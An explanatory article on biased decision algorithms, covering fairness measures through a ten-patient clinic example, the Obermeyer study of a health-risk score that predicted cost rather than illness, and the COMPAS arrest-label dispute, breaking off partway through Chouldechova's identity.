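# Biased decision algorithms and the social history of their data: what statistical analysis can and cannot show

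## What an algorithmic inference is and what the dispute is about

A decision algorithm is a computer program that helps an organisation decide about people, such as whom a bank lends to, which defendants a judge releases before trial, or which patients a hospital offers extra care. Most of these programs make predictions by finding patterns that link what an organisation knew about people to what later happened to them, then applying those patterns to new people. Philosophers call this step from recorded cases to new ones an inductive inference. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* treats the output of machine learning as such an inference, a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence and does not necessarily follow from it.

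Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026), traces the subject back to the computerised banking of the 1950s. By 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had distinguished between bias that a computer system inherits from social institutions and bias that arises in its engineering or use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* dates the debate in its present form to 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that helps US officials decide on bail, sentencing and parole. ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones.

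Part of that debate is about evidence. Such programs learn from records that hospitals, police forces, tax offices and welfare agencies produced for their own purposes, such as billing an insurer, logging an arrest or recovering a debt. The dispute is over whether an algorithm's conclusions can be judged by mathematics alone, from the records as they stand, or whether one also needs the *data history*, meaning the institutions, decisions and measuring practices that produced the records.

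### A clinic with ten patients

Suppose a clinic in a town divided by a river can send a nurse on weekly visits to some of its patients, and wants to choose those who will be most ill over the coming year. How ill a patient will be is the *target*, the thing the decision-maker wants to know. The clinic's files don't record this, but they do record hospital stays. The clinic therefore uses "at least one hospital stay in the following twelve months" as its *label*, the recorded outcome that the algorithm learns to predict. This label is a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one.

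The *features* are the input variables the algorithm uses to make predictions. This clinic uses two, the number of medicines a patient takes regularly and the number of emergency visits in the past year. In *training*, a program goes through several thousand old files that contain both the features and the later hospital stays, and adjusts the weight of each feature until its predictions fit the recorded stays as closely as possible. Suppose that, after rounding, the resulting rule gives one point for each medicine and two for each emergency visit. A patient with five medicines and two emergency visits gets nine points, which is the patient's *risk score*.

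To turn a score into a decision, the clinic needs a *threshold*, say seven points, at or above which the nurse visits. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write this as a function. If x stands for a person's features, s(x) for the score and t for the threshold, the decision d(x) is 1 when s(x) ≥ t and 0 otherwise. They also derive t from the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. In the simplest case, it is the cost of acting divided by the benefit of averting the harm. If a year of visits costs a quarter of what an averted hospital stay is worth, and the visits work, the clinic should visit everyone whose risk is at least 25 per cent, and look up which point score corresponds to that risk. The threshold therefore depends on a judgement about what matters that does not come from the training data.

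Before relying on the score, the clinic tests it on ten patients from an earlier year. None of them had a nurse, so nurse visits cannot have changed what happened to them.

| Patient | River bank | Score | Flagged (7 or more) | Hospital stay within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | North | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | North | 7 | Yes | No |
| 4 | North | 4 | No | Yes |
| 5 | North | 2 | No | No |
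| 6 | South | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | South | 7 | Yes | No |
| 8 | South | 4 | No | Yes |
| 9 | South | 2 | No | No |
| 10 | South | 2 | No | No |

### Measuring how the score treats the two banks

*Calibration across groups* means that people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. In symbols, with Y = 1 for a person who has the outcome, Pr(Y = 1 | score, group) = Pr(Y = 1 | score). At seven points, one of the two patients on each bank went into hospital. At four points, the only patient on each bank did, and at two points nobody did. Nine points occurs only in the north, so the banks can't be compared at that score. On these records, the score is calibrated across the two banks.

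The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the algorithm flags. Two northern patients stayed out of hospital (3 and 5) and the algorithm flagged one, which gives 1/2. Three southern patients stayed out (7, 9 and 10) and it flagged one, which gives 1/3. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the algorithm misses. Three northern patients went into hospital and it missed one (patient 4), which gives 1/3. Two southern patients went in and it missed one (patient 8), which gives 1/2. When the decision is whether to offer help, a miss is usually the worse mistake, and the rate of misses is higher in the south.

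A score can therefore be calibrated and still make its mistakes unevenly. The comparison also depends on the denominator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses "false positive rate" for a different fraction, false alarms as a share of everyone flagged. Computed that way, the rates are 1/3 for the north and 1/2 for the south, so the north now looks better off instead of worse. Subtracting each rate from 1 gives the share of flags that prove right. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) defines predictive parity as equality of this share across groups, and points out that a well-calibrated score can fail that test at a given threshold. The clinic's score fails it, with shares of 2/3 in the north and 1/2 in the south.

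Ten patients are too few to support any conclusion about a real clinic. If patient 8 had stayed at home, the southern false negative rate would have dropped from 1/2 to zero. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that the usual measures often produce violations that are essentially noise in small groups, and miss real gaps in large ones because auditors compare every gap with the same fixed cut-off. He proposes testing each gap for statistical significance and calculating the smallest disparity that the data could reveal for a group of a given size.

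### What a statistical audit examines

A *statistical audit* examines a system using only its inputs, its outputs and the recorded outcomes. The table above is a small audit file, with a prediction, a recorded outcome and a group for each person.

Outsiders rarely get even this much. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An auditor may receive only totals for each group, which count the people the system flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, passed over correctly and passed over wrongly. An auditor may instead receive individual records with the system's predictions. At the third level, the auditor has individual records without predictions and must train a copy of the system from what is known of its design. The totals would be enough to compute both of the clinic's error rates, but checking its calibration requires the scores.

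An audit of a small sample can misidentify which group is disadvantaged. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits on a file of about 25,000 people released on parole, using a model that flagged one racial group seven percentage points more often than the other. In more than one in ten random samples of 1,000 records, the wrong group appeared to be disadvantaged. With 500 records, this happened in one in four samples. Missing demographic data also makes audits less reliable, and *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that most institutions that run audits hold incomplete records of characteristics such as race and sex.

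Still, the method has great practical value because it does not depend on what is inside the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least "black-box" access, meaning they can enter cases and observe the outputs, partly because one standard procedure then works for many different systems. The method can also reveal problems no one had suspected, as it did with a health-risk score that predicted costs.

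In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) ask for access to the system's inner workings and for what they call outside-the-box access, meaning documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's internal tests. Research has been moving in this direction. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, describes a shift from testing single components to studying the organisation around them.

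An inquiry into data history overlaps with this but starts before any developer was involved. At the clinic, a researcher would use admission rules, payment schedules and interviews with staff to find out how the hospital decides whom to keep overnight, what counts as an emergency visit, and who in town tends not to come in. This would explain how a "yes" or a "no" got into the last column, which no error rate shows.

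### Two positions

On one view, how good a score is as a prediction depends only on how its predictions compare with what happened, not on how the world came to be that way. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), a philosophical source for this view, tests fairness criteria on invented people whose only group membership is the room they are in, so social history cannot affect the result. It concludes that, of the many criteria on offer, only a form of calibration is necessary for fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel apply the same idea to real populations. They grant that differences in reoffending rates are a product of past social and economic discrimination, but argue that this does not make an estimate of a person's present risk inaccurate. They think it misleading to call an algorithm or its data unfair "for accurately identifying existing statistical patterns."

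The clinic example shows why this is attractive. Suppose more northerners end up in hospital because a tannery once poisoned the wells on the north bank. The poisoning was an injustice, but Patient 1 is still very ill, nine points is the right score, and the nurse should go.

The opposing view is that labels and group categories are products of institutions, so nobody can tell what the numbers mean without knowing how those institutions made them. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) trace the trouble to a habit that computer science students learn in their first week, which is to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out where these came from. They argue that the narrowest frame takes the choice of labels as given. A wider frame lets researchers look for bias in the data but still treats it as a mathematical defect. Only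 a frame that includes the people and institutions around the model can support a claim that the whole arrangement is fair. The economist Diane Coyle (2018) makes the point about statistics generally, writing that even official figures show society as their compilers saw it and that the categories they use are not neutral.

The same problem can arise at the clinic. Suppose the hospital is on the north bank and the last bus over the bridge leaves at six. Patient 9, in the south, was as ill as patient 4, but her neighbour nursed her at home, so her row in the table is marked "No". If she counts as ill, the southern false negative rate rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the false positive rates on the two banks become equal, and the score is no longer calibrated at two points. All three results change even though the table's entries stay the same. *Label bias* is a gap between label and target that differs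 systematically between groups, as it would if the bus schedule kept many southerners at home.

The camps are closer than this suggests. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning", and insist that designers define and measure the outcome carefully. They treat history as a possible source of measurement error, which no longer matters once the measurement is sound. The camps then disagree mainly about whether anyone can know that the measurement is sound without examining the history. Some technical researchers have moved towards the other camp on this question. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), on résumé screening, accepts that a fairness assessment can be no more reliable than its labels, and *False Confidence* (2026), on medical images, asks that every fairness claim include the source of its reference labels.

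Some of the disagreement is also about what "algorithm" means. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, observes that people on one side use the word for a piece of mathematics, which it seems silly to accuse of prejudice, while their critics mean a whole computing system at work in an office or a court, which can obviously discriminate. Stinson uses it for something in between, a set of rules for a particular task. Alphabetical order, for example, is harmless for forming equal queues at a conference desk, but it favours people named Abraham over people named Zhang when something scarce goes to whoever comes first.

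### Detecting, explaining, deciding

"Can one analyse a biased algorithm by mathematics alone?" runs together at least three questions, and a person may well answer them differently.

One question is whether analysis of the data can *detect* a disparity. At the clinic, subtracting one false negative rate (1/3) from the other (1/2) reveals a disparity in predicting recorded hospital stays. Whether there is also a disparity in predicting illness depends on how the bus affected which sick people got to the hospital.

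Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a group's higher false positive rate can have different causes. The decision-maker may hold that group to a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or the group may have a higher base rate, meaning that a larger share of its members have the outcome. The clinic uses one threshold for everybody, so its records can rule out the first cause. They cannot show why three in five northerners went into hospital but only two in five southerners. The tannery or the bus could produce that pattern, and so could chance, with only ten patients.

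The clinic still has to decide what to do. It could lower the threshold for the south, pay for a later bus, use a nurse's examination instead of hospital stays as the label, or leave things alone. The camps largely agree that statistics cannot settle this choice. Selbst and colleagues argue that there is no mathematical way to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness, because the choice depends on what each error does to people. They contrast a false positive in résumé screening, which wastes one interview, with one in a criminal court, which can keep someone locked up. Corbett-Davies and Goel, from the other side, recommend separating the estimation of risk from the choice of policy, since a correct estimate of a 20 per cent risk does not determine how to act on it. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, likewise treats the reasons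 for objecting to a group difference as a separate, moral subject. The moral question would remain even with perfect records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out Deborah Hellman's argument that an organisation has a moral reason not to carry an earlier injustice forward, even when its data are accurate, though other reasons can outweigh it.

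## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run high-risk care management programmes, which give extra help to patients with complicated long-term illnesses. Dedicated nurses coordinate these patients' treatment, and clinics reserve appointment slots for them. The help is expensive, so the organisations that pay for it rely on commercial software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one such product gave to patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

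By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and health policy researcher, put the figure for this one product at 70 million, citing its maker, in a 2023 interview, the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*

Researchers who study commercial algorithms usually work from outside and have to guess at the mechanism. Obermeyer and his co-authors could do their study because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and its objective, meaning the quantity its developer had trained it to predict. They also had medical records and insurance claims showing what happened to each patient afterwards. This is more access than an auditor gets at any of the three levels that Zaccour and colleagues describe. The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished, and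 no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

### How the hospital used the score

The sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and gave no other race or ethnicity. All were primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Many appear in more than one year, so the researchers counted in patient-years, 11,929 for Black patients and 88,080 for white patients. A lack of insurance can't explain any difference between the groups, because everyone was insured, 71.2 per cent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal scheme that mainly covers people over 65.

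The hospital ranked patients by score, and those above the 97th percentile qualified for the care programme automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the patient's primary care doctor background information and asked whether the programme would help, but it did not consider patients with lower scores.

The features came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital understood the target to be how much care a patient would need.

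### Equal costs, unequal illness

The researchers tested calibration across groups twice, once against the label and once against measures of health.

At every score level, Black and white patients later had similar average costs. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor with only the scores, the recorded costs and the patients' race would have found little difference to report.

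The score failed as a measure of health. The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions, a standard summary of overall illness. At the 97th percentile of the score, where entry to the programme became automatic, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more conditions than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8 on average).

Physical measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) was 5.7 millimetres of mercury higher. Their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had worse kidney function, higher cholesterol and more severe anaemia. Using clinical trials and long-term studies of other patients, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the blood pressure gap corresponded to a 7.6 per cent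 difference in the death rate, and the HbA1c gap to a 30 per cent difference. Both figures are extrapolations, since nobody counted deaths at this hospital, but they give an idea of how serious the gaps were.

The programme might also have improved the health of the people it enrolled, which would make a good score look wrong in hindsight. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

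### Why an accurate cost prediction understates illness

The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses.

This is easy to miss in the overall averages, because Black patients cost 12 per cent more than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540). But they also had nearly 60 per cent more chronic conditions (1.90 on average against 1.20).

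Suppose, for example, that a year's treatment for one chronic condition costs $3,000 when the patient is white and $2,500 when the patient is Black, and that an algorithm predicts every patient's costs perfectly. It gives the same score, $15,000, to a white patient with five conditions and a Black patient with six. In general, if the health system spends k dollars per condition on members of a group, a patient from that group with score R has R/k conditions. At the same score, patients from a group with a smaller k are therefore sicker. More training data or a better algorithm would not help, because the predictions are already perfect.

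Leaving out race doesn't prevent this either. With only diagnoses as features, two patients with the same diagnoses would have received the same score. But the features also included the previous year's procedures and costs, so a patient who had received less care had a record showing lower costs. That is presumably how a score that didn't use race could match the costs of both groups so closely.

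The researchers' own data could not explain why the system spent less on Black patients, so they drew on other research. They cite evidence that poverty can limit the use of care even among insured people, because of distance, transport, inflexible jobs and child care. They also point to discrimination and to the relationship between patients and doctors. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black primary care provider took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white provider. Other studies have found lower trust in medicine among Black patients. Some researchers trace this partly to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

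Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they often received care late. Still, nobody has worked out how much of the $1,801 each of these causes accounts for. The hospital's records were enough to measure the gap, but explaining it depends on historical and social research that the records don't contain.

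### How a vague aim became a cost

Data scientists use the term *problem formulation* for turning an organisation's aim into a variable that an algorithm can predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows one example closely, based on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. A company called CarCorp in the paper passed the details of would-be car buyers with poor credit to dealers who might lend to them, and it wanted to send the dealers better "leads".

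Nobody could say exactly what a good lead was. The team first decided that a good lead was a person who could get a loan, and then that a person could get a loan if a dealer would approve it. Data on dealers' decisions were limited, and market research suggested that dealers usually approved people with credit scores above 500. So the team tried to predict whether a person's credit score was above 500. Passi and Barocas describe the result as a "chain of proxies". The company halted the project when it couldn't make that prediction accurately.

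Each link was reasonable, and each changed who would benefit. An algorithm that matched people to dealers would have given nearly everyone some chance of a loan, but it would have repeated any prejudices the dealers had. An algorithm with a cut-off at 500 might have introduced dealers to people they would normally have turned away, but it would have excluded everyone below 500, including people dealers had lent to before. Passi and Barocas don't think either is obviously better. They also observed that the team never openly debated the ethics of the choice, and that the availability and price of data influenced it much more.

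The care programme relies on a similar chain of substitutions. A hospital wants to know which patients the programme would help most. This is a causal question, because the answer depends on how each patient would do with a nurse and without one. Developers sidestep it by assuming that the people with the greatest needs benefit most, but no column in the data records need. Information about illness is scattered across blood pressure readings, test results, prescriptions and hospital stays. Cost is a single number, and insurers hold it for everyone because hospitals bill for everything they do. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is in many data sets and needs no cleaning.

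Predicting cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it graded them on how well they predicted costs, so one designed to predict illness would probably have received a worse grade. Predicting cost also made some sense, since one purpose of the programme is to save money.

Total cost was a poor fit for what these programmes achieve, though. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review, care management mainly prevents sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A developer who started from that evidence might have predicted only the avoidable costs, those of emergency visits and hospital stays, or illness itself.

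### Three estimates of what a change would do

The study contains three sets of before-and-after figures. People often run them together, although they come from different exercises and answer different questions.

The abstract's figures come from a simulation in which the Black share of patients above the score's 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers compared the white patient just above that line with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the line were equally ill.

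This procedure expresses the size of the disparity. A hospital could not follow it as a rule, because it uses each patient's race and the illnesses recorded in the year that the score was supposed to predict. As described, it also never admits a white patient from below the line, however ill, so 46.5 per cent is not the share that ranking everybody by illness would produce.

In the second exercise, the researchers retrained the algorithm. They built three new predictors in the same way and from the same kind of features, again without race, and changed only the label. They trained each one on two thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third. The table describes the patients whom each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

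| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor does best on its own label, but the differences are modest. The largest is in total costs, where switching from the cost label to the health label reduces the share captured from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent. The same switch almost doubles the Black share of the group, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. Someone comparing the three predictors on accuracy alone might well see little difference and choose the one with the tidiest data.

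These figures are a better guide than the simulation to what a hospital could achieve, since a hospital could run these predictors. They start from 14.1 per cent instead of 17.7 because the baseline is the researchers' own cost predictor, tested on part of the data, rather than the commercial score. The baselines differ, so comparing 26.7 with the simulation's 46.5 per cent doesn't show how much of the possible improvement retraining achieves.

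The third set of figures came from the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national file of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients after the researchers contacted it. By one measure, Black patients in that file had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

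The 84 per cent refers to surplus illness at a given score. It doesn't measure how many more Black patients would have entered a programme, and it comes from an experiment on stored data, not a change to the product. The experiment shows that the original finding was not limited to one hospital, and suggests that a developer can remove most of the measured disparity while still partly predicting cost.

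### What the doctors changed

Doctors could use their own judgment for patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, and they might notice those whose risk the score had underestimated.

Patients were enrolled in the programme in 1.3 per cent of patient-years, and 19.2 per cent of those belonged to Black patients. To find out how much of that share was due to human judgement, the researchers simulated a hospital that enrolled people at random from each score level, at the observed rates. The simulated group was 18.3 per cent Black. If the hospital had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the share would have been 26.9 per cent. If it had ignored the commercial score and enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health overall, it would have been 29.2 per cent.

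Doctors' involvement made little difference to who got help at this hospital. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even this may overstate their effect, because the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 per cent was not statistically significant in their own test (P = 0.83). The 19.2 per cent also reflects more than doctors' judgement, since eligibility depended on matters such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. The people enrolled accounted for 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions, while a group of the same size chosen by predicted health would have accounted for 7.6 per cent.

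### Does a count of diagnoses measure illness?

In a later article for policymakers, Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, members of the research team argue that an audit like theirs needs only the scores and some data on the outcome that matters. The auditor doesn't have to know why a label is biased. But the outcome data also depend on how they were collected, so the count of chronic conditions is open to the same suspicion as the costs.

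The count of conditions comes from diagnosis codes, and doctors enter a diagnosis only for patients they have seen. White patients in the sample made 4.94 outpatient visits a year and Black patients 4.31. If Black patients saw doctors less often relative to how ill they were, some of their conditions are probably missing from the data. The study would then understate the gap at the 97th percentile, where it counted 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients.

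The error may not run in this direction. Black patients made almost twice as many emergency visits (0.35 a year against 0.19) and spent more days in hospital. A patient treated in hospital may be given more diagnosis codes than an equally ill patient who saw a family doctor. One can't calculate the net effect without knowing how each setting records diagnoses.

The laboratory measures largely address this. A blood sugar reading does not depend on how a doctor codes diagnoses or what an insurer pays. Five kinds of measurement all agreed with the count, which would be odd if coding and billing had produced the disparity. The measurements also capture severity, which the count ignores because well-controlled diabetes and dangerous diabetes each add one to the total.

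The hospital's readings can't establish the exact size of the gap, because they cover only people who came in and had the test. The blood pressure measure, for example, is the share of a patient's clinic visits with a reading above 139. If doctors tended to order blood tests for Black patients only when something was visibly wrong, the Black patients with results would be sicker than Black patients generally, and the gap would look too large. If the sickest people stayed away, it would look too small. Settling the size would require examining a random sample of patients, whether or not they had sought care, but it seems very hard to doubt that a disparity exists.

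The remedy has the same weakness, because an algorithm that learns from recorded conditions treats a man with undiagnosed diabetes as if he didn't have it. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer suggested training on test results instead: "among people who got tested for something, what did the test show?" The label would then no longer depend on billing or coding, but it would still depend on who gets tested.

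### A reanalysis in 2026

Because the patients' records are confidential, Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic data set of artificial records that imitate the real ones. It has 48,784 patient-years, of which 11 per cent belong to Black patients. In November 2026 Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used it to ask how the score comes to underrate Black patients, which the original comparison had left open. Black patients may be concentrated among the kinds of patients whom the score underrates whatever their race, or the score may underrate them compared with otherwise similar patients.

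The researchers first converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, using a curve that never falls as the score rises. They then trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to predict the number of conditions from 148 facts about the previous year, excluding race and sex. They used the forest to sort patients into five "pockets" of similar cases, counting two cases as similar if many of the trees put them on the same final branch. Finally, they measured the score's errors in a part of the data that had played no role in forming the pockets.

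The converted score was accurate on average, predicting 1.35 conditions where the records showed 1.36, but it was wrong in all five groups of patients. In the group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, about a third of the total, it predicted 0.78 conditions too few. In the other four it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many, so the errors cancelled out in the average. A second way of grouping the data picked out the 3 per cent of cases with kidney disease and the most earlier conditions. For these, the score predicted 4.3 conditions, and the records showed 7.7.

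The score underestimated the number of conditions Black patients had by 0.65 more than it did for white patients, and both mechanisms contributed. The high-blood-pressure pocket contained 49 per cent of Black patient-years and 33 per cent of white patient-years. Within that pocket, the score still underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients', and Modenesi and colleagues detected gaps in two of the other four pockets as well.

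The published figures give a rough estimate of the balance if we treat the four healthier pockets as one. The average error in the high-blood-pressure pocket is about 1.2 conditions lower than elsewhere, and an extra 16 in every 100 Black patient-years fall there. Concentration therefore accounts for about 0.16 × 1.2, or 0.2, of the 0.65 gap, and most of the gap lies between patients who look alike in last year's records.

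If concentration were the only problem, the developer could keep the cost label and raise the predictions for the sickest patients of every race. The gap between similar patients needs a different repair, and changing the label seems to work. Modenesi and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to predict costs and the other to predict conditions. The second showed no detectable racial gap in any pocket, though a small overall gap of 0.13 conditions remained.

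They also found a difference between the sexes that a comparison by race alone would have missed. Relative to men, the model trained on costs overestimated women's conditions by 0.73, and it did so in every pocket. The model trained on conditions showed no such gap. The cost label seems to distort the ranking of patients in more than one way, and an auditor finds only the distortions related to attributes recorded in the data. For the commercial score itself, the difference between the sexes was much smaller, at 0.11.

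These records are artificial, so the exact numbers shouldn't be carried over to real patients. The audit also still measures illness by recorded conditions, and Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that an audit cannot detect bias in the outcome it uses. This limitation matters for the score's largest overestimate, which was for a pocket of patients who had no routine laboratory tests but relatively high earlier costs. The score predicted 0.92 conditions for them, and the records showed 0.20. These patients may have been healthier than their costs suggested, or their illnesses may have gone unrecorded, since people without tests are the least likely to have their illnesses on file.

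### What has happened to cost labels since 2019

The study did not name the product. Press reports, including one summarised in KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019), identified the seller as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in the same month. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that the regulators called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" and told the company either to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it. They reasoned, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, that relying on past spending favours white patients because they have had better access to care.

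Optum replied that its cost model was highly predictive of cost, as designed, and was only one part of a product that also checked for gaps in patients' care. The study had confirmed that the model predicted cost well. But cost was only the label the model was trained to predict, and the regulators had asked about the target, which was illness.

At the time, the researchers were working with the developer without pay and hoped a future version would use a better label. In 2023 Obermeyer recalled that the people he dealt with there were "genuinely motivated to fix it". There appears to be no public record of whether Optum changed the label in the product it sells, or how the New York inquiry ended.

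Nearly all the further evidence about cost labels in other settings comes from the same researchers. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide for organisations that use such tools, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues report that they worked with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, and replicated the original study in other settings. The most common cause of bias they found was a label that didn't match the target. Obermeyer added in the 2023 interview that several insurers had asked his team to check algorithms much like the first one, and that the ones predicting costs "were all biased". He was less definite about whether the repairs succeeded, saying that they had worked in those settings or that he would expect them to.

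The team has published no figures for these later cases in either place. The Brookings article also discloses that Obermeyer has received speaking or consulting fees from insurers, including Anthem and Independence Blue Cross. The reports may still be accurate, but they are much weaker evidence than the 2019 study, which others can check against released code and data.

Obermeyer observed that most of the organisations he worked with had no list of the algorithms they were using and nobody responsible for them, which helps to explain why so little is on record. When his team suggested listing and testing each algorithm, every organisation said that it sounded like a lot of work. An organisation with no list and nobody responsible could hardly report whether it had replaced its cost labels.

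In KFF's June 2026 podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since his study. A related reform is better documented publicly. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from formulas that use race as an input. That reform would not have changed Optum's score, which never used race.

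## Arrest records as a measure of crime in the COMPAS dispute

Obermeyer and colleagues could check a cost label against blood tests, but there is no comparable test for crime. A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial may want to know whether that person will commit another offence, and the closest available record is whether police arrested them again. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute used that record to measure reoffending.

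### ProPublica's count

Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS, which stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the county mainly uses the scores to decide whether to release or detain a defendant before trial.

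The journalists used Florida's strong open-records laws to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

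ProPublica used a new arrest within two years as the label. It took the period from Northpointe's guide, which describes the score as a prediction of "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date didn't count. The two-year sample had 7,214 people. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a flag. The results for the two largest groups follow.

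| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags followed by a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Share of the group with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |

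ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* summarises Northpointe's rebuttal that the proper test is predictive parity. COMPAS did well on that test, with 63 and 59 per cent of flags in the two groups followed by a new arrest. Other critics of ProPublica found that the score was also calibrated across groups.

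As at the clinic, which group looks worse off depends on the denominator. False alarms make up 37 per cent of flags for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white defendants, when measured as a share of flags rather than of people with no new arrest.

### Why both could be right

Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two findings are linked by arithmetic. Her identity uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

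- p is the base rate, here the share of the group with a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags followed by a new arrest.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest. The score catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

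FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people have a new arrest. The score flags 300 of them, and since 60 per cent of flags are correct, it also flags 200 of the 500 people without a new arrest, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the second group, 300 people have a new arrest. The score flags 180 of them and 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 17 per cent.

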